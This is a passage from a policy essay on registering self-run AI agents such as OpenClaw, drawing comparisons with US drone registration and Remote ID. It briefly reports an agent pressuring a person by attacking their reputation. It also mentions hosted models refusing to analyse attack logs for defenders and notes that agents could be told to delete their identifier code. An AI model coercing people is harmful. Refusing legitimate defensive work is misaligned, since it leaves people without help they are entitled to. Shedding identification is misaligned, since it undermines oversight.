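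Cost is another objection. A copy of OpenClaw's security policy in Docs.rs' *moe-reference 1.3.5* describes the project as a "labor of love" with no budget to pay people who report flaws. A large company can spread the fixed costs of a licence over its customers, but OpenClaw charges its users nothing.

If compliance took one person's full working time, it would occupy a tenth of the staff that OpenClaw's foundation lists. Microsoft, which builds its Scout agents on OpenClaw's technology, could easily spare one person. The objection that compliance is harder for small projects than for large companies is weaker for OpenClaw than it was in January, because the foundation's donors include OpenAI, but most small projects don't have a donor of that size.

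Maintainers also cannot see whether a copy of their software is sorting school emails or defrauding pensioners, though they can publish warnings and repair flaws. A law could require the software to report back to them, but the open-source licence allows anyone to remove the reporting code. Users with bad intentions would be the most likely to remove it and the least likely to register, so the paperwork would fall mainly on honest hobbyists.

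This is a good argument against making maintainers responsible for every copy. It is less convincing against asking users to identify themselves to a bank, because the bank can refuse users who don't.

Open-source builders can also be the victims of unidentified agents. In February 2026 the programmer Willison (2026) criticised an agent for publicly attacking someone's reputation to pressure them into accepting its code. An identifier could give the target somewhere to complain. The OpenClaw Foundation has convened councils on agent identity and agent profiles. Builders might well accept identifiers that users control and still oppose a compulsory register.

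### Why self-run agents are hard to leave out

Exempting everyone who runs their own agent would be simple, but it could cause problems because open-weight models are now only months behind the best hosted ones.

If a government required licences for hosted agents because of a dangerous new ability, people might be able to run an unlicensed agent with a similar ability within a year. Companies that disliked the licence conditions could also move their agents onto their own machines.

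The strongest open-weight models are still difficult to run at home. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, needs about 500 GB of memory, far more than an ordinary laptop has. Most people would have to rent machines or pay a company that hosts the model. Compute providers therefore have more leverage over agents that run on these models than over an OpenClaw installation that uses a hosted model.

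Rules that made open-weight models hard to obtain would also affect defenders. Hugging Face used an open-weight model to investigate the July break-in after hosted models refused to analyse the attack logs. It would make more sense to base duties on what an agent can access than on whether its model is open.

### What happened when the United States registered drones

The United States has tried to register hobbyists and home-built machines before. In December 2015 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began requiring owners of drones above 250 grams to register, including people who had built their own. Hobbyists gave their name and contact details, paid $5 for a three-year registration, and put the same registration number on every drone they owned.

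Nearly 300,000 owners registered in the first 30 days, and about 820,000 had registered by May 2017. A cheap online form can evidently reach a lot of hobbyists. These totals don't give a compliance rate, though, because nobody knew exactly how many owners had not registered.

In May 2017 a federal appeals court struck down the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) requirement that hobbyists register their drones. John Taylor, a drone owner who argued his own case, pointed to a 2012 law that barred the FAA from making new rules about model aircraft. The court agreed with him in *Taylor v. Huerta*, and the FAA offered refunds. Congress restored the requirement that December. The court ruled on the FAA's legal powers, not on whether registration was useful. An agency that used a general consumer protection law to register agents people run at home might face a similar challenge, so Congress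 would do better to grant the power explicitly.

Registration did not help someone on the ground identify a drone overhead, so in 2021 the FAA issued a rule on Remote ID, a radio signal that gives the drone's position, the position of the operator or the take-off point, and a serial number or temporary session number. People nearby can receive the signal on a phone, but only the FAA and authorised agencies can match the number to an owner. The FAA had proposed requiring drones to also send this information over the internet to private companies, but it dropped that requirement from the final rule.

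The owner of a home-built drone can comply with the FAA's remote identification rule by attaching a separate broadcast module, which can be moved from one drone to another. Owners without a module can fly at sites that the FAA has approved for clubs and schools. When the rule began to apply to pilots in September 2023, modules were scarce and many sites were still waiting for approval, so the FAA delayed enforcement until March 2024. A rule requiring identifiers for agents could cause similar problems if it took effect before free software for the identifiers was ready.

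Enforcement has also been weak. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that police forces had limited knowledge of Remote ID. The FAA was working on a way for police to look up drone owners but had no timetable. In many places, a pilot who broadcast nothing probably ran little risk of a penalty.

Agents would be harder to regulate than drones. A hobbyist normally flies one drone at a time and keeps it in sight, whereas an OpenClaw user can start a hundred agents and have them contact banks in ten countries, some of which may not recognise an American register. A drone owner can easily check the FAA's 250-gram threshold with kitchen scales, but there is no similarly easy test for an agent's autonomy. Most drone owners buy a finished machine with Remote ID built in. OpenClaw's maintainers could likewise turn on an identifier by default,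 but a user could tell the agent to delete that part of its own code.

Registering the owner avoids one of these problems, because the owner needs only one entry however many agents they run. A law could also create a rough equivalent of the approved flying sites by exempting agents that have no access to payments or to other people's systems. The owner would then have to register only before connecting an agent to a bank.
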